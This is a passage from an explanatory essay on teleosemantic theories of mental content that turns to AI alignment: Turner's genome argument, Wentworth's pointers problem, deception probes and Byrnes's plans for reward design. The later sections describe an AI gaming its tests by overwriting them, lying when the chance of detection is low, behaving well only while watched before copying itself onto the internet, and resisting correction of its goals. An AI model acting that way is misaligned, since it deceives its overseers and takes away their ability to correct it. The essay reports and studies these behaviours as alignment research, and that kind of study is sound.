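| Millikan | Wrong: no food | Wrong: no venomous spider | Wrong: no mother | Wrong: no danger |
| Neander | Correct | Correct | The theory doesn't cover the readout, but its detector was correct | The theory doesn't cover it |
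| Papineau | No definite answer | No definite answer | If goslings have desires, the boot doesn't satisfy this one | Wrong, if the output counts as a belief |
| Shea | Wrong: no food | Wrong: no venomous spider | Wrong: no mother | Wrong: no danger |

Dretske and Shea differ on the spider detector because Dretske requires certainty. Suppose that, on 1% of the occasions when something moved near our ancestors, it was a venomous spider. Suppose also that the detector fired on 60% of those occasions and on 2% of the others (all of these numbers are invented). When it fired, the probability of a venomous spider was

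(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23.

This is far below 1, so the signal never indicated venomous spiders in Dretske's strict sense, and evolution can't have recruited it for indicating them. It may have indicated a certain shape and movement, which the centipede also has. But 23% is much higher than 1%, so the signal meets Shea's condition for a correlation. If jumping away helped only when the animal was a venomous spider, Shea and Millikan would both count the centipede as an error.

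Their answer depends on facts about our ancestors that nobody knows. Some centipedes have a venomous bite, and if avoiding them also helped our ancestors, the content may be closer to "venomous animal here", and the detector's response to a centipede would sometimes be correct. For Neander, the response would be mistaken only if it were triggered by something without the right shape and movement. Frogs with a damaged thalamus do make the corresponding error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

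The gosling is more complicated because it has both an innate detector and a readout that the detector trains. The detector responds to almost any large, conspicuous thing, so Neander would probably say that it represented the boot correctly. Following something helped ancestral goslings when it was their mother, so for Millikan the readout should mean "mother here", and it is wrong every time the gosling sees the boot.

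Dretske's theory could support either view of the readout. Evolution recruited the whole imprinting system because it usually picked out a mother, but this gosling's learning attached the readout to a boot. The gosling is recognising the boot correctly if learning gave the readout its function, but mistaking it for its mother if evolution did. On Papineau's theory, if the gosling wants anything, it wants to be near its mother, so staying beside the boot does not satisfy that desire.

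### Which content is more useful

Paul Pietroski imagined a case to show that the contents assigned by a theory like Millikan's can be implausible. Animals called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation for this reason alone.

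On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and the kimu don't represent red at all. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously wants to see red. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and replies that an animal must be able to represent properties that can't directly affect its senses. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent a plant as food, because it can't see that the plant is nutritious.

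A laboratory mouse is in a similar position to the kimu. It may never have seen a hawk, but it runs from a black disc that grows overhead. Neander's kind of content, "dark thing expanding overhead", is better for predicting what the mouse will run from. Millikan's kind, "predator attacking", is better for explaining why the circuit exists and why running from the disc is a waste of effort. The claim that the mouse has an innate representation of predators could mean either, but only Neander's kind describes the information that reaches the midbrain.

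### A content learned within one life

When Byrnes hears that a spider is behind him, his readout's output could mean that a spider is there, that there is danger, or just that the innate detector is about to fire.

Learning may have given the readout a function. Dretske thought conditioning could recruit a signal, and the learning rule does strengthen connections that help predict the teaching signal. It is less clear that this counts as selection, because the rule adjusts weights by small amounts and doesn't choose between competing versions. Justin Garson has proposed a looser definition, which requires only that some things last longer than others, not that they be copied. Connections that survive while others disappear would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says philosophers have not agreed how far to widen the definition.

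Millikan has an answer that doesn't depend on this. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to camouflage it. On an unfamiliar patch of seabed, these mechanisms may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had. The pattern still has the function of hiding this octopus in this place, and it gets that function from the mechanisms that made it. Similarly, a new readout could get its function from the evolved learning system that trained it. If that system evolved to warn of danger, the readout can represent danger even if it responds to thoughts that none of our ancestors had.

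The possible contents differ in the hypothetical case of a woman who lives for years in a house with no spiders and many harmless centipedes. Her innate detector fires at the centipedes, so her readout learns to respond when she thinks about them. Later, a friend correctly tells her that there is a centipede behind her, and the readout responds. Its output is right if it means "the detector would fire at this", but wrong if it means "danger", in which case the readout has inherited the detector's mistake. The first meaning fits Dretske's theory more naturally, since the readout learned by matching the detector. "Danger" fits Millikan's theory better, because the innate circuit that uses the output evolved to protect people from harm.

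Neander's theory doesn't directly cover this case. She explains the content of perception by what causes the signal, but a prediction comes before the event it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that thoughts of tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. Neander intends her theory only for perception, so this gap isn't a mistake in it.

The readout gets its information through the woman's concept of a centipede, but the concept need not be part of what the readout represents. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that existing representations can keep a new one connected to the world without being its components. The readout could respond to her concept of a centipede this year and her concept of a wasp next year, and represent danger both times. Her twin's readout could have the same content even if it relied on entirely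 different neurons. On these theories, two signals can share a content because they have the same function, even if the concepts that activate them have different addresses and codes.

### Indeterminacy

Jerry Fodor once devised a teleological theory himself but became one of the approach's harshest critics. He argued that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally useful, and there would be no fact about whether the frog's signal was for flies or for small, dark, moving things.

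The usual reply is that only one of two properties may have caused the benefit. Pumping and thumping occurred together in every ancestral heart, but only the pumping kept the animals alive. This answers Fodor's version of the objection well, but it doesn't help when several properties each contributed. Neander describes a gene in an antelope that changes the shape of its haemoglobin. The antelope's blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can graze on higher ground, where the grass is richer, and it becomes healthier and has more young. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's signal helped both because it responded to dark moving things and because the frog then ate them.

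Functions alone therefore don't fix the content. Millikan and Neander each add a rule for choosing one link in the chain, and their rules give fairly definite answers. They still disagree with each other, but that may not be a serious problem for simple animals. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content of the frog's signal indefinite.

It is also hard to explain why a perception is about an object and not about the light that the object reflects, since the eye responds to both. In Neander's view, natural selection favoured the frog's response to the light as a means of responding to the thing in front of it. Peter Schulte has extended her theory by giving a central role to *perceptual constancies*, such as a white shirt still looking white when the light changes. A signal that stays the same while the light varies is unlikely to be about the light. In a forthcoming paper listed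 on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar challenges this extension with evidence about colour.

If representing an object requires constancy, the mouse's looming detector may not represent one. It may not distinguish a bird from a smaller, nearer beetle, so its signal might be about only the dark patch growing on the retina. The mouse would still run just as fast, but the detector would be even less like a concept of a hawk.

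### New contents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious objection to teleosemantic theories is that nobody has explained how they apply to sophisticated concepts. Food and predators affected our ancestors' survival in ways that could have shaped a signal. Quarks affected it too, but they are in everything, so a signal that picked them out could not have helped. The concept of democracy is difficult to explain because democracy is recent, and the concept of a unicorn because unicorns don't exist.

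Papineau's theory has particular trouble with new desires. Somebody might want to dance round a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. If nobody has wanted this before, the desire has never produced anything that natural selection or learning could have favoured, so the theory seems to imply that it has no content. Papineau could reply that the person builds the desire from concepts that got their contents from older desires. But he would then have to explain why some desires get their contents from their parts while others get them directly from their effects.

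More modest theories apply only to simple representations and leave the rest to some other explanation. Kim Sterelny limits his theory to innate representations, and expects "appalling difficulties" for any teleological theory of human beliefs and desires. Millikan is more ambitious. She thinks people have evolved mechanisms for learning to recognise particular kinds of thing, such as faces. When somebody learns a person's face, the mechanism for faces acquires the function of recognising that person.

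This might work for the face of a colleague, but it is harder to see how it would work for the concept "colleague". It isn't obvious which learning mechanism would give the concept its function, or what condition in the world that mechanism evolved to track. The theories therefore explain innate detectors better than they explain the learned concepts that innate circuits need to find. They also don't help explain how a circuit could find those concepts, because knowing what a pattern means doesn't reveal which neurons carry it.

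### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. It would talk like Davidson and fool his friends. But it would have no ancestors and no past, so its parts would have no functions if functions depend on a history of selection. Teleosemantics then implies that Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, which many people find absurd.

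Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on what looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nothing ever gave this part the function of measuring fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, although people would be tempted to say that the gauge is broken. Dretske thought we should be equally suspicious of our intuition about Swampman.

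Millikan and Neander argue that such intuitions can't settle the matter. People once knew water only by its look and taste, and would have mistaken a different liquid with the same look and taste for water, which is H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, having a history might turn out to be part of what makes a state represent something, even if this isn't obvious to us.

This reply is weaker if Swampman is conscious. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain. If so, Swampman would have the experience of seeing red, and it would be odd to deny that something seems red to him. Dretske avoids this by denying that Swampman is conscious, but anyone who finds the original result absurd is unlikely to find this denial more plausible.

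Some philosophers conclude more generally that science should classify things only by what they are able to do. Swampman's kidneys would then count as kidneys, but a patient's failed kidneys would not. For some purposes, biology seems to need to classify things by their history, whether or not psychology does.

The objection applies only to the claim that the signals from Byrnes's readouts are about anything. It doesn't affect the argument about wiring, because the readouts would work even in a brain without a history. If somebody told Swampman there was a spider behind him, the same neurons would fire as in Davidson, and he would turn round just as quickly.

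### Inherited information

Natural selection can also make a genome match an animal's environment, so that a mouse is ready for hawks before it has met one. Shea thinks the genome then literally contains information about that environment.

Shea applies his four conditions to DNA. A version of a gene spreads because it produces a trait that suits some feature of the environment. It therefore becomes more common where that feature exists, so the gene and the feature are correlated. The consumer is the whole process of development, which turns the fertilised egg into an animal with the trait. The gene represents that the environment has the feature and also carries an instruction to produce the trait. Shea accepts that development may need many other conditions besides the gene to produce the trait.

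Shea's account requires that passing on traits is a function of DNA and not just something it happens to do. His evidence includes the mechanisms that check copied DNA for mistakes and repair them. Single-celled organisms also have these mechanisms, which therefore can't have evolved only to protect the copies within a body.

Some critics accept that this describes how evolution works but deny that it explains how an individual develops. Shea counts Lehrman among them and once conceded the point himself. He now argues that animals can acquire a useful trait either by detecting something in their surroundings or by relying on their genes, and that development reads information in both cases. *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* replies that nothing in development counts as reading. If the reply is right, genes could still carry information from one generation to the next, but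 comparing a growing embryo to someone who looks things up would be misleading.

Even if Shea is right, the information a gene carries is about the environment in which the gene spread. It can't include where a child's cortex will store the concept "colleague", because that place varied between her ancestors and so never correlated with any gene.

### Representing kin without the concept of kin

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed a kinship index that relies on cues such as growing up in the same home. If the index evolved because it led people to help their relatives and avoid sex with them, Millikan's and Shea's theories imply that its content is something like "close relative" rather than the cues themselves, because the index had to correspond to real relatives for those reactions to be useful. The index can have this content in a child who doesn't yet know what a cousin is, without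 an inherited connection to whatever she later learns about families.

An innate motive therefore doesn't imply an innate concept. Even if people have an inborn aversion to incest, and that aversion must represent relatives, the genome need not give it access to the concept of a relative. The index represents relatives because of what it evolved to do, in the way that a bacterium's magnet might represent a lack of oxygen, although nobody thinks the bacterium has a concept of oxygen.

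The index and the concept can also conflict. A Taiwanese couple whose families raised them together know that they aren't related, but they may feel as if they were. Millikan would say that the index misrepresents them as kin. Neander's approach, if it extended this far, would imply that the index correctly records that they grew up together. If Shea is right about genes, the couple also inherited information that the children in a household are usually related, which was not true of their household.

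The woman whose unknown half-brother writes to her has the opposite problem, because her concept of a brother is active but the index has received no cues. Calling the index a representation of kin doesn't explain how the letter could affect it. The letter would raise the index's value only if some learned connection ran from what she now believes about him to the cells that carry the index.

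## Giving a brain-like AGI motives that refer to what it has learned

An engineer who wanted a brain-like AGI to care about trees would face much the same difficulty as the genome. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that, roughly as the brain does, learns a world-model and acts on a *reward function*, the part of the program that computes the reward. The engineer has to write the reward function before training starts, when the AGI has no concept of a tree for the reward to depend on.

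The obvious solution is a program that counts the trees the AI believes exist and prefers outcomes with more of them. Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that nobody could write this program before training. He says he began to question many of his beliefs about human values when he realised that the genome must face the same obstacle.

### A trilemma and a pointers problem

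Turner concludes that at least one of these must be true:

1. Designers can overcome the obstacle, and the genome already has.
2. The genome has overcome it in some way that designers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly refer to most of the interesting things that people think about.

The list covers every case, since the genome either has this access or lacks it. Turner argues for the third possibility, but thinks either the first or the third would be enormous news for AI alignment. If the first is true, every human brain contains a working solution. If the third is true, people come to care about their friends and families without one, so an AI might be able to do the same. However, the third possibility leaves open how hard the problem is for designers, because an engineer can examine a finished network to find a concept, while a genome has no such access to a finished brain.

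John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI trying to learn his values might show him pictures of two possible worlds and ask which he prefers. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He would prefer the other world, but he probably wouldn't notice the difference from the pictures, so he would rank the two about equally. *The pointers problem distilled* points out that an AI trained on such rankings would optimise for people's estimates of what they value, and would treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable.

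Wentworth's explanation is that people value things they believe in but don't observe, which he calls *latent variables*. Someone who loves trees, for example, cares about forests she will never visit. To act on her behalf, an AI would have to match her concept of a forest to something in its own world-model, which might contain no good match. If she wanted to please her grandmother's ghost, it would be unclear what the AI should try to do. So even if engineers could read every concept in the AI, they would still have to decide which, if any, corresponds to what she cares about.

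### What designers can do that evolution couldn't

Turner contrasts evolution, which had many tries but no intelligence, with designers, who can plan but will get very few tries at AGI. Evolution could discard animals whose motives served them badly and continue with the rest. Designers can't safely do this with powerful AGIs, because one with the wrong motives might prevent anyone from trying again.

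Designers can also wait until the AI has learned what a tree is, show it labelled pictures, and record which parts of the network respond. If they copy the network, the concept will have the same address and code in every copy, whereas the genome needs a method that works separately in each new brain.

Researchers already search language models for concepts in this way. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from a network's internal activity, often by computing a weighted sum, much like a learned readout. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3. One set of training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading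 or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set so that a probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

This is a good result for such an abstract concept, but the researchers didn't think it was good enough for a robust defence. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged responses will be deceptive, so engineers who used the probe to punish deception would mostly be punishing honest answers.

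Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) located character traits in two smaller language models, starting from written descriptions of traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They had each model answer questions under instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, then subtracted the average neural activity in one condition from the average in the other to get a direction for that trait. They then trained the models further on various kinds of data. The farther a model's activity moved along a trait's direction, the more strongly its answers tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

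Both teams found their concepts after the models had learned them, so the results are consistent with Turner's claim about what designers can know in advance. Concepts are also easier to find in language models than they would be in a brain-like AGI because, as Marblestone notes in Asterisk, a language model's knowledge is fixed once training ends. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its concepts might move from where engineers had found them.

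### Rewards for what sensors can detect

The engineer could avoid the search by pointing cameras at a plot of land, counting the trees with an ordinary image classifier, and rewarding the AI for each one. Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on the AI's outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that almost every reward function in the literature is of this kind.

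The reward function is a tiny part of the program, but it greatly affects what the AI ends up doing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. If it gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, it will become extremely good at winning. If the engineers swap the two numbers, it will become extremely good at losing instead.

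Unlike the rules of Reversi, which determine exactly who has won, the tree classifier can determine only what looks like a tree, so an AI could earn the same reward by putting a poster of a tree in front of the camera. This is *specification gaming*, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. In an example Byrnes mentions, a coding system that gets points whenever its program passes a set of tests can score well by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

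His main example is lying. Engineers might want to punish an AI for lying, but the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Suppose a successful lie is worth 1 to the AI and getting caught costs it 9 (these numbers are the author's own). If the probability of getting caught is *q*, the expected value of lying is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

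Lying is therefore worthwhile whenever *q* is below 0.1. A larger penalty would lower this threshold but could never bring it to zero, and a more capable AI could find more lies below it. Byrnes expects such an AI to learn that breaking rules unnoticed is generally a good thing. It might then cooperate as long as people were watching, while looking for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

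Wentworth once suggested that the intended motive might be simpler than the unintended one, in which case the AI could learn it first and the engineers could discourage anything more complicated. Byrnes doubts this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An AI has to model what people believe both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them, but he thinks it would learn the second motive first, because that motive is more directly connected to people getting annoyed.

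### Rewards for what the AI is thinking

A reward function could also depend on the AI's internal activity. Byrnes calls such a function *non-behaviourist* or *interpretability-based*, because it has to interpret that activity. For trees, the engineers could use the arrangement he proposes for spiders. Whenever the camera's classifier detected a tree, it would train a readout on the AI's internal activity. The readout could then reward the AI for thinking about a forest that no camera can see.

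As with secondhand praise, the thought would produce a real reward and not just a prediction of one, so the AI wouldn't learn to ignore forests it can't see.

Byrnes illustrates the difference between the two kinds of reward function with an imaginary being called Omega, who offers him a button that gets his wife a bubble tea but vaporises a distant planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering would be as unpleasant as stubbing his toe. An AI with a behaviourist reward function would not have this reason to refuse. Byrnes attributes his reaction to a readout that learns to recognise people when they are physically present, then keeps responding to thoughts about others without further updates.

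An AI rewarded whenever its tree concept is active could also get as much reward as it likes by imagining forests, so the readout would have to distinguish believing that a tree exists from imagining one. Byrnes points out that a reward isn't safe just because it depends on the AI's thoughts. A reward for satisfying curiosity, for example, depends on what the AI already knows, and he thinks it makes misalignment worse.

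Researchers have begun to train language models using signals from inside the models. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) built a dataset of 65,000 examples that paired truthful answers with deceptive ones, and used a lie detector to help decide which answers to favour in training. With a realistic detector, one training method consistently kept the rate of deception below 25%, but another could produce models that deceived more than 85% of the time. In 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire trained a 12-billion-parameter model with rewards based on internal features related to whether its claims were factual. The trained model was 58% less likely than the original to make things up, and did about as well on standard tests.

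The Goodfire result is encouraging for reducing a common kind of error. But training against a readout can make the readout less reliable, so the result is weaker evidence about an AI that has a strong motive to deceive its designers and can plan how to get around them.

### Attaching value to a concept after training

In 2023, Byrnes proposed choosing an AI's motive only after the AI had formed the relevant concept. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* starts with an analogy. If the person you most admire told you that the moon is wonderful, and this made a deep impression on you, you might spend more time looking at the moon, volunteer to go there, and object strongly to a villain who planned to blow it up. On his account, your brain would have attached a high value to the concept "moon", which would then affect every thought that contains it.

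The engineers would do something similar to an AGI. The AGI would first learn about the world, including what people mean by "human flourishing". The engineers might find that concept by recording which of the AGI's neurons were active when a character in a video said those words. They would then edit its *value function*, the learned system that estimates how good a thought or plan is, so that this pattern of activity received a very high value.

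In a simple model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the engineers gave "tree" a value of 10 and everything else a value of 0, and trees had 60% of the weight in a plan to plant an orchard, the plan would be worth 6. A plan to build a car park on bare ground would be worth 0. The AGI would therefore prefer the orchard, even if it had never been rewarded for planting anything.

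The neurons that the engineers found might stand for a person saying "human flourishing" in a video rather than the concept itself, so the engineers would need to check what else made the neurons respond. This would be harder with a concept like "I am being sincerely helpful", because they could label it only while the AGI was being sincere, and an AGI that was pretending might behave in exactly the same way. They would also have to intervene after the AGI had learned the concept but before it was willing and able to stop them.

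After the edit, every other value would be at zero, so the AGI might not charge its batteries unless it remembered that doing so helps people to flourish. Byrnes would let some value spread to useful steps like this, but the AGI might then come to value those steps for their own sake. He hopes that "human flourishing" would keep a much higher value than anything else, but he isn't sure.

Byrnes argues that the AGI wouldn't deceive itself about whether people were flourishing. By analogy, he says that if he loved the moon, he wouldn't tape a white paper circle to his ceiling and make himself believe it was the moon, because he would judge the plan by his present values. A commenter replied that people do this all the time, citing bodybuilders who inject an oil that makes their muscles look bigger and people who say they value peace and harmony but just avoid conflict. Byrnes answered that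 people have all kinds of motivations, so a bodybuilder may not have wanted real muscle in the first place.

He worries more about *concept extrapolation*, how the AGI would apply a concept to situations unlike those in which it learned the concept. Today's trees are alive, woody, tall and leafy. If the AGI could make something tall and leafy but not woody or quite alive, its tree concept might fit well in some respects and badly in others. The engineers would have assigned the concept a high value without deciding which of these features mattered.

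Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem when the concept is something like "human flourishing", because the phrase partly means "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own feelings about it, so their judgement seems to extend naturally to new cases. The AGI would have the concept without those feelings.

Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes, was more hopeful in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023). He considered this one of the two most promising plans he had found, partly because it is specific, practical and relatively simple. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about it since 2023.

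### When to stop changing what the AI wants

Byrnes now thinks of choosing a reward function and editing values directly as two ends of a spectrum. At one end, the reward function keeps changing what the AI wants until the AI's desires match the reward too closely, including the reward's mistakes. He calls this *over-sculpting*. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI might learn to force people to praise it by kidnapping their families.

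In *under-sculpting*, the changes stop early or happen only in some situations. The AI's desires then depend on what it happened to learn before the changes stopped, and on how its concepts change afterwards. An AGI that permanently valued "tree" highly would be an extreme case, because no later reward could correct it if it began to count the wrong things as trees.

People sometimes under-sculpt their own desires on purpose. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never had a chance to learn how rewarding they are. Someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects and so changes the reward. These decisions are sensible for people, but if an AI interfered with its own reward function in this way, its designers would find it much harder to predict what it would try to do.

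An AGI would usually have a reason to protect its desires from change. Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament. He would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he would then give up the campaign. An AGI with long-term goals could refuse correction for the same reason. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want and see themselves as becoming wiser.

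*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a dilemma. Suppose engineers train a readout to recognise honesty from labelled cases. If they keep training it, the AI will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer mean what the engineers intended, perhaps because it has invented new technology. If they stop, the readout may apply an outdated notion of honesty to a changed world-model, and a readout for trees would have the same problem.

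One reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested treating the reward as evidence of what is valuable, rather than as the valuable thing itself. An AI unsure whether its reward was accurate would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case it later discovered it had been wrong. But somebody would still have to specify what the reward was evidence of, which leads back to the pointers problem.

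### Reproducing human social drives

Byrnes's other plan is to give an AGI something like the innate drives that make people care about each other. He would reproduce the rewards for a friend's happiness and for a friend's approval, which he attributes to the compassion/spite circuit, and leave out the rewards for an enemy's suffering and for picking fights. The AGI would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could find. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways to provide them:

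- The AGI could have human-like emotions itself, and use them to interpret other people's, as Byrnes thinks the brain does.
- It could learn about emotions by watching a lot of video of people, after which engineers would find and label the relevant concepts.
- Engineers could build this part of the world-model by hand.

Byrnes compares building by hand to what most evolutionary psychologists think the genome does, though he thinks they are wrong. He suspects the idea is incoherent. Engineers could easily write a list of emotions, but specifying how each one is connected to faces, voices and situations would be much harder, and he thinks the AGI would have to learn those connections. He currently leans towards labelling concepts after the AGI has learned them, although the engineers would still have to decide when to stop training the readouts.

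Once the AGI had these concepts, its designers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval it cared about, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

But the AGI might not care about the right things. If its detectors for people were too narrow, it could be as indifferent to humans as most people are to bacteria. If they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Culture and motivation also affect which creatures people care about, so a person who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them when her friends do.

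The rewards could also produce the wrong behaviour towards people. An AGI that wanted only to make people happy might strap everybody to tables and give them heroin. Wanting their approval could restrain it, but could also lead it to brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes also worries that people are honest partly because they might get caught, and the chance of that might become negligible for an AI much more capable than the people around it.

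Byrnes thinks pride may provide a better restraint. People can behave well because they care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into approving. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, even if the other person wouldn't mind much. He thinks he does this because he sees himself as honest. An AGI's pride might not survive, though, if the AGI became far more powerful than anyone whose opinion it had once cared about.

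Byrnes considers two ways an AGI could come to take pride in honesty. It might copy people it admired, as a man might become a wine expert because his friends are impressed by wine experts. Or the pride might grow out of something it already enjoyed, as a man who loves wine might come to take pride in knowing about it. Byrnes prefers the second, because an AGI that wanted to impress people would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would try to make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would become proud of sharing what it had worked out.

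His favourite version is an argumentative, truth-seeking AGI that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what their options are. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

### What the brain can teach designers

Byrnes considers alignment for brain-like AGI unsolved and possibly unsolvable. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says that editing an AGI's desires and giving it human-like social instincts both have "severe issues". But at least a few humans turn out wise and kind, which he takes as proof that a reward function can produce such motives in principle. His biggest concern about copying human instincts is that they may work well only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power. If so, the human example is weaker evidence that these instincts would work in an AGI, which would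 meet neither condition.

Turner and Pope are more hopeful. If the genome can't detect thoughts about family, fairly simple reward circuits and ordinary learning must be enough to make most people care about their families. The engineer might therefore not need to find the tree concept. She could reward an AI for looking after real trees early in its training, and it might come to value them as children come to value their caregivers. In 2022, Turner proposed a similar way to train an AI to value diamonds. The AI would eventually understand itself well enough to protect its values from unwanted change.

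The human example gives some support to this view, since people do come to care about things that no innate circuit could recognise. But evolution had many generations to adjust those simple circuits, and it didn't have to meet a specification. Some people love trees and others barely notice them, and nobody counts this as a failure of the human reward system. The engineer needs the AI to value trees in particular, and to keep valuing them when it becomes much more powerful. Byrnes would add that the result could depend on the order in which the AI learned things, or even on the random numbers used to start its training.

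Marblestone advises mapping the brain's innate circuits. He thinks any brain-like AGI would need a steering system, and probably learned readouts too if the system is to use learned concepts. Researchers could compare related species with different social instincts to learn which circuits and teaching signals produce friendliness. They could then imitate the brain's methods without copying it exactly. He warns that even if researchers understood perfectly how the human brain steers itself, they might still not know how to steer a superintelligence.

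He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has become more optimistic because of maternal instinct. A baby has a lot of control over its mother, even though she is far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls the idea wacky-sounding but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme. Rodents do have hypothalamic neurons for parental care, which researchers could study. However, parental instincts rely on cues that can mislead, as when a small bird exhausts itself feeding a cuckoo chick. A mother also often overrules her baby for its own good, and most people would not want an AGI to treat them that way.

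This may matter less if language models lead to AGI, because they learn human concepts from text before reward training begins. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that learning from text gives a model a range of possible behaviours and that reward training then selects among them. The commenter also pointed out that developers can write principles in ordinary language and have another language model use them to produce the reward. The engineer could then write "trees", and the model computing the reward would already have learned what the word means.

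This removes the timing problem in Turner's example, because the concept exists before anyone designs the reward. The other problems are harder to solve. A language model that scores answers for honesty can still miss a convincing lie, so it may reward answers that only look honest. It also has to judge from the information it receives, like Wentworth with his pictures.

Another reader, commenting on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, thought that a language model might still acquire decent social instincts from human writing and later training, and pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations. The reader also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture. Hardly anybody before the 18th century felt the impartial compassion that utilitarians recommend, but some people now feel it strongly after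 long exposure to the idea.

Byrnes replies that strange scenarios aren't necessarily new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A better test would be a world as unfamiliar to the model as ours would be to an ancient Egyptian. He also thinks his argument about lying would apply to future language models if most of their ability came from reward training rather than from text.

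He doubts that language models will reach AGI by his definition, and guesses that their progress will level off first. In December 2025 he acknowledged that it hadn't leveled off yet, and the models have kept improving since. If he is wrong, Marblestone says, his model of the brain won't be very relevant to AI safety. It could still be right about the brain, since people learn what a colleague is from far less text than language models are trained on.
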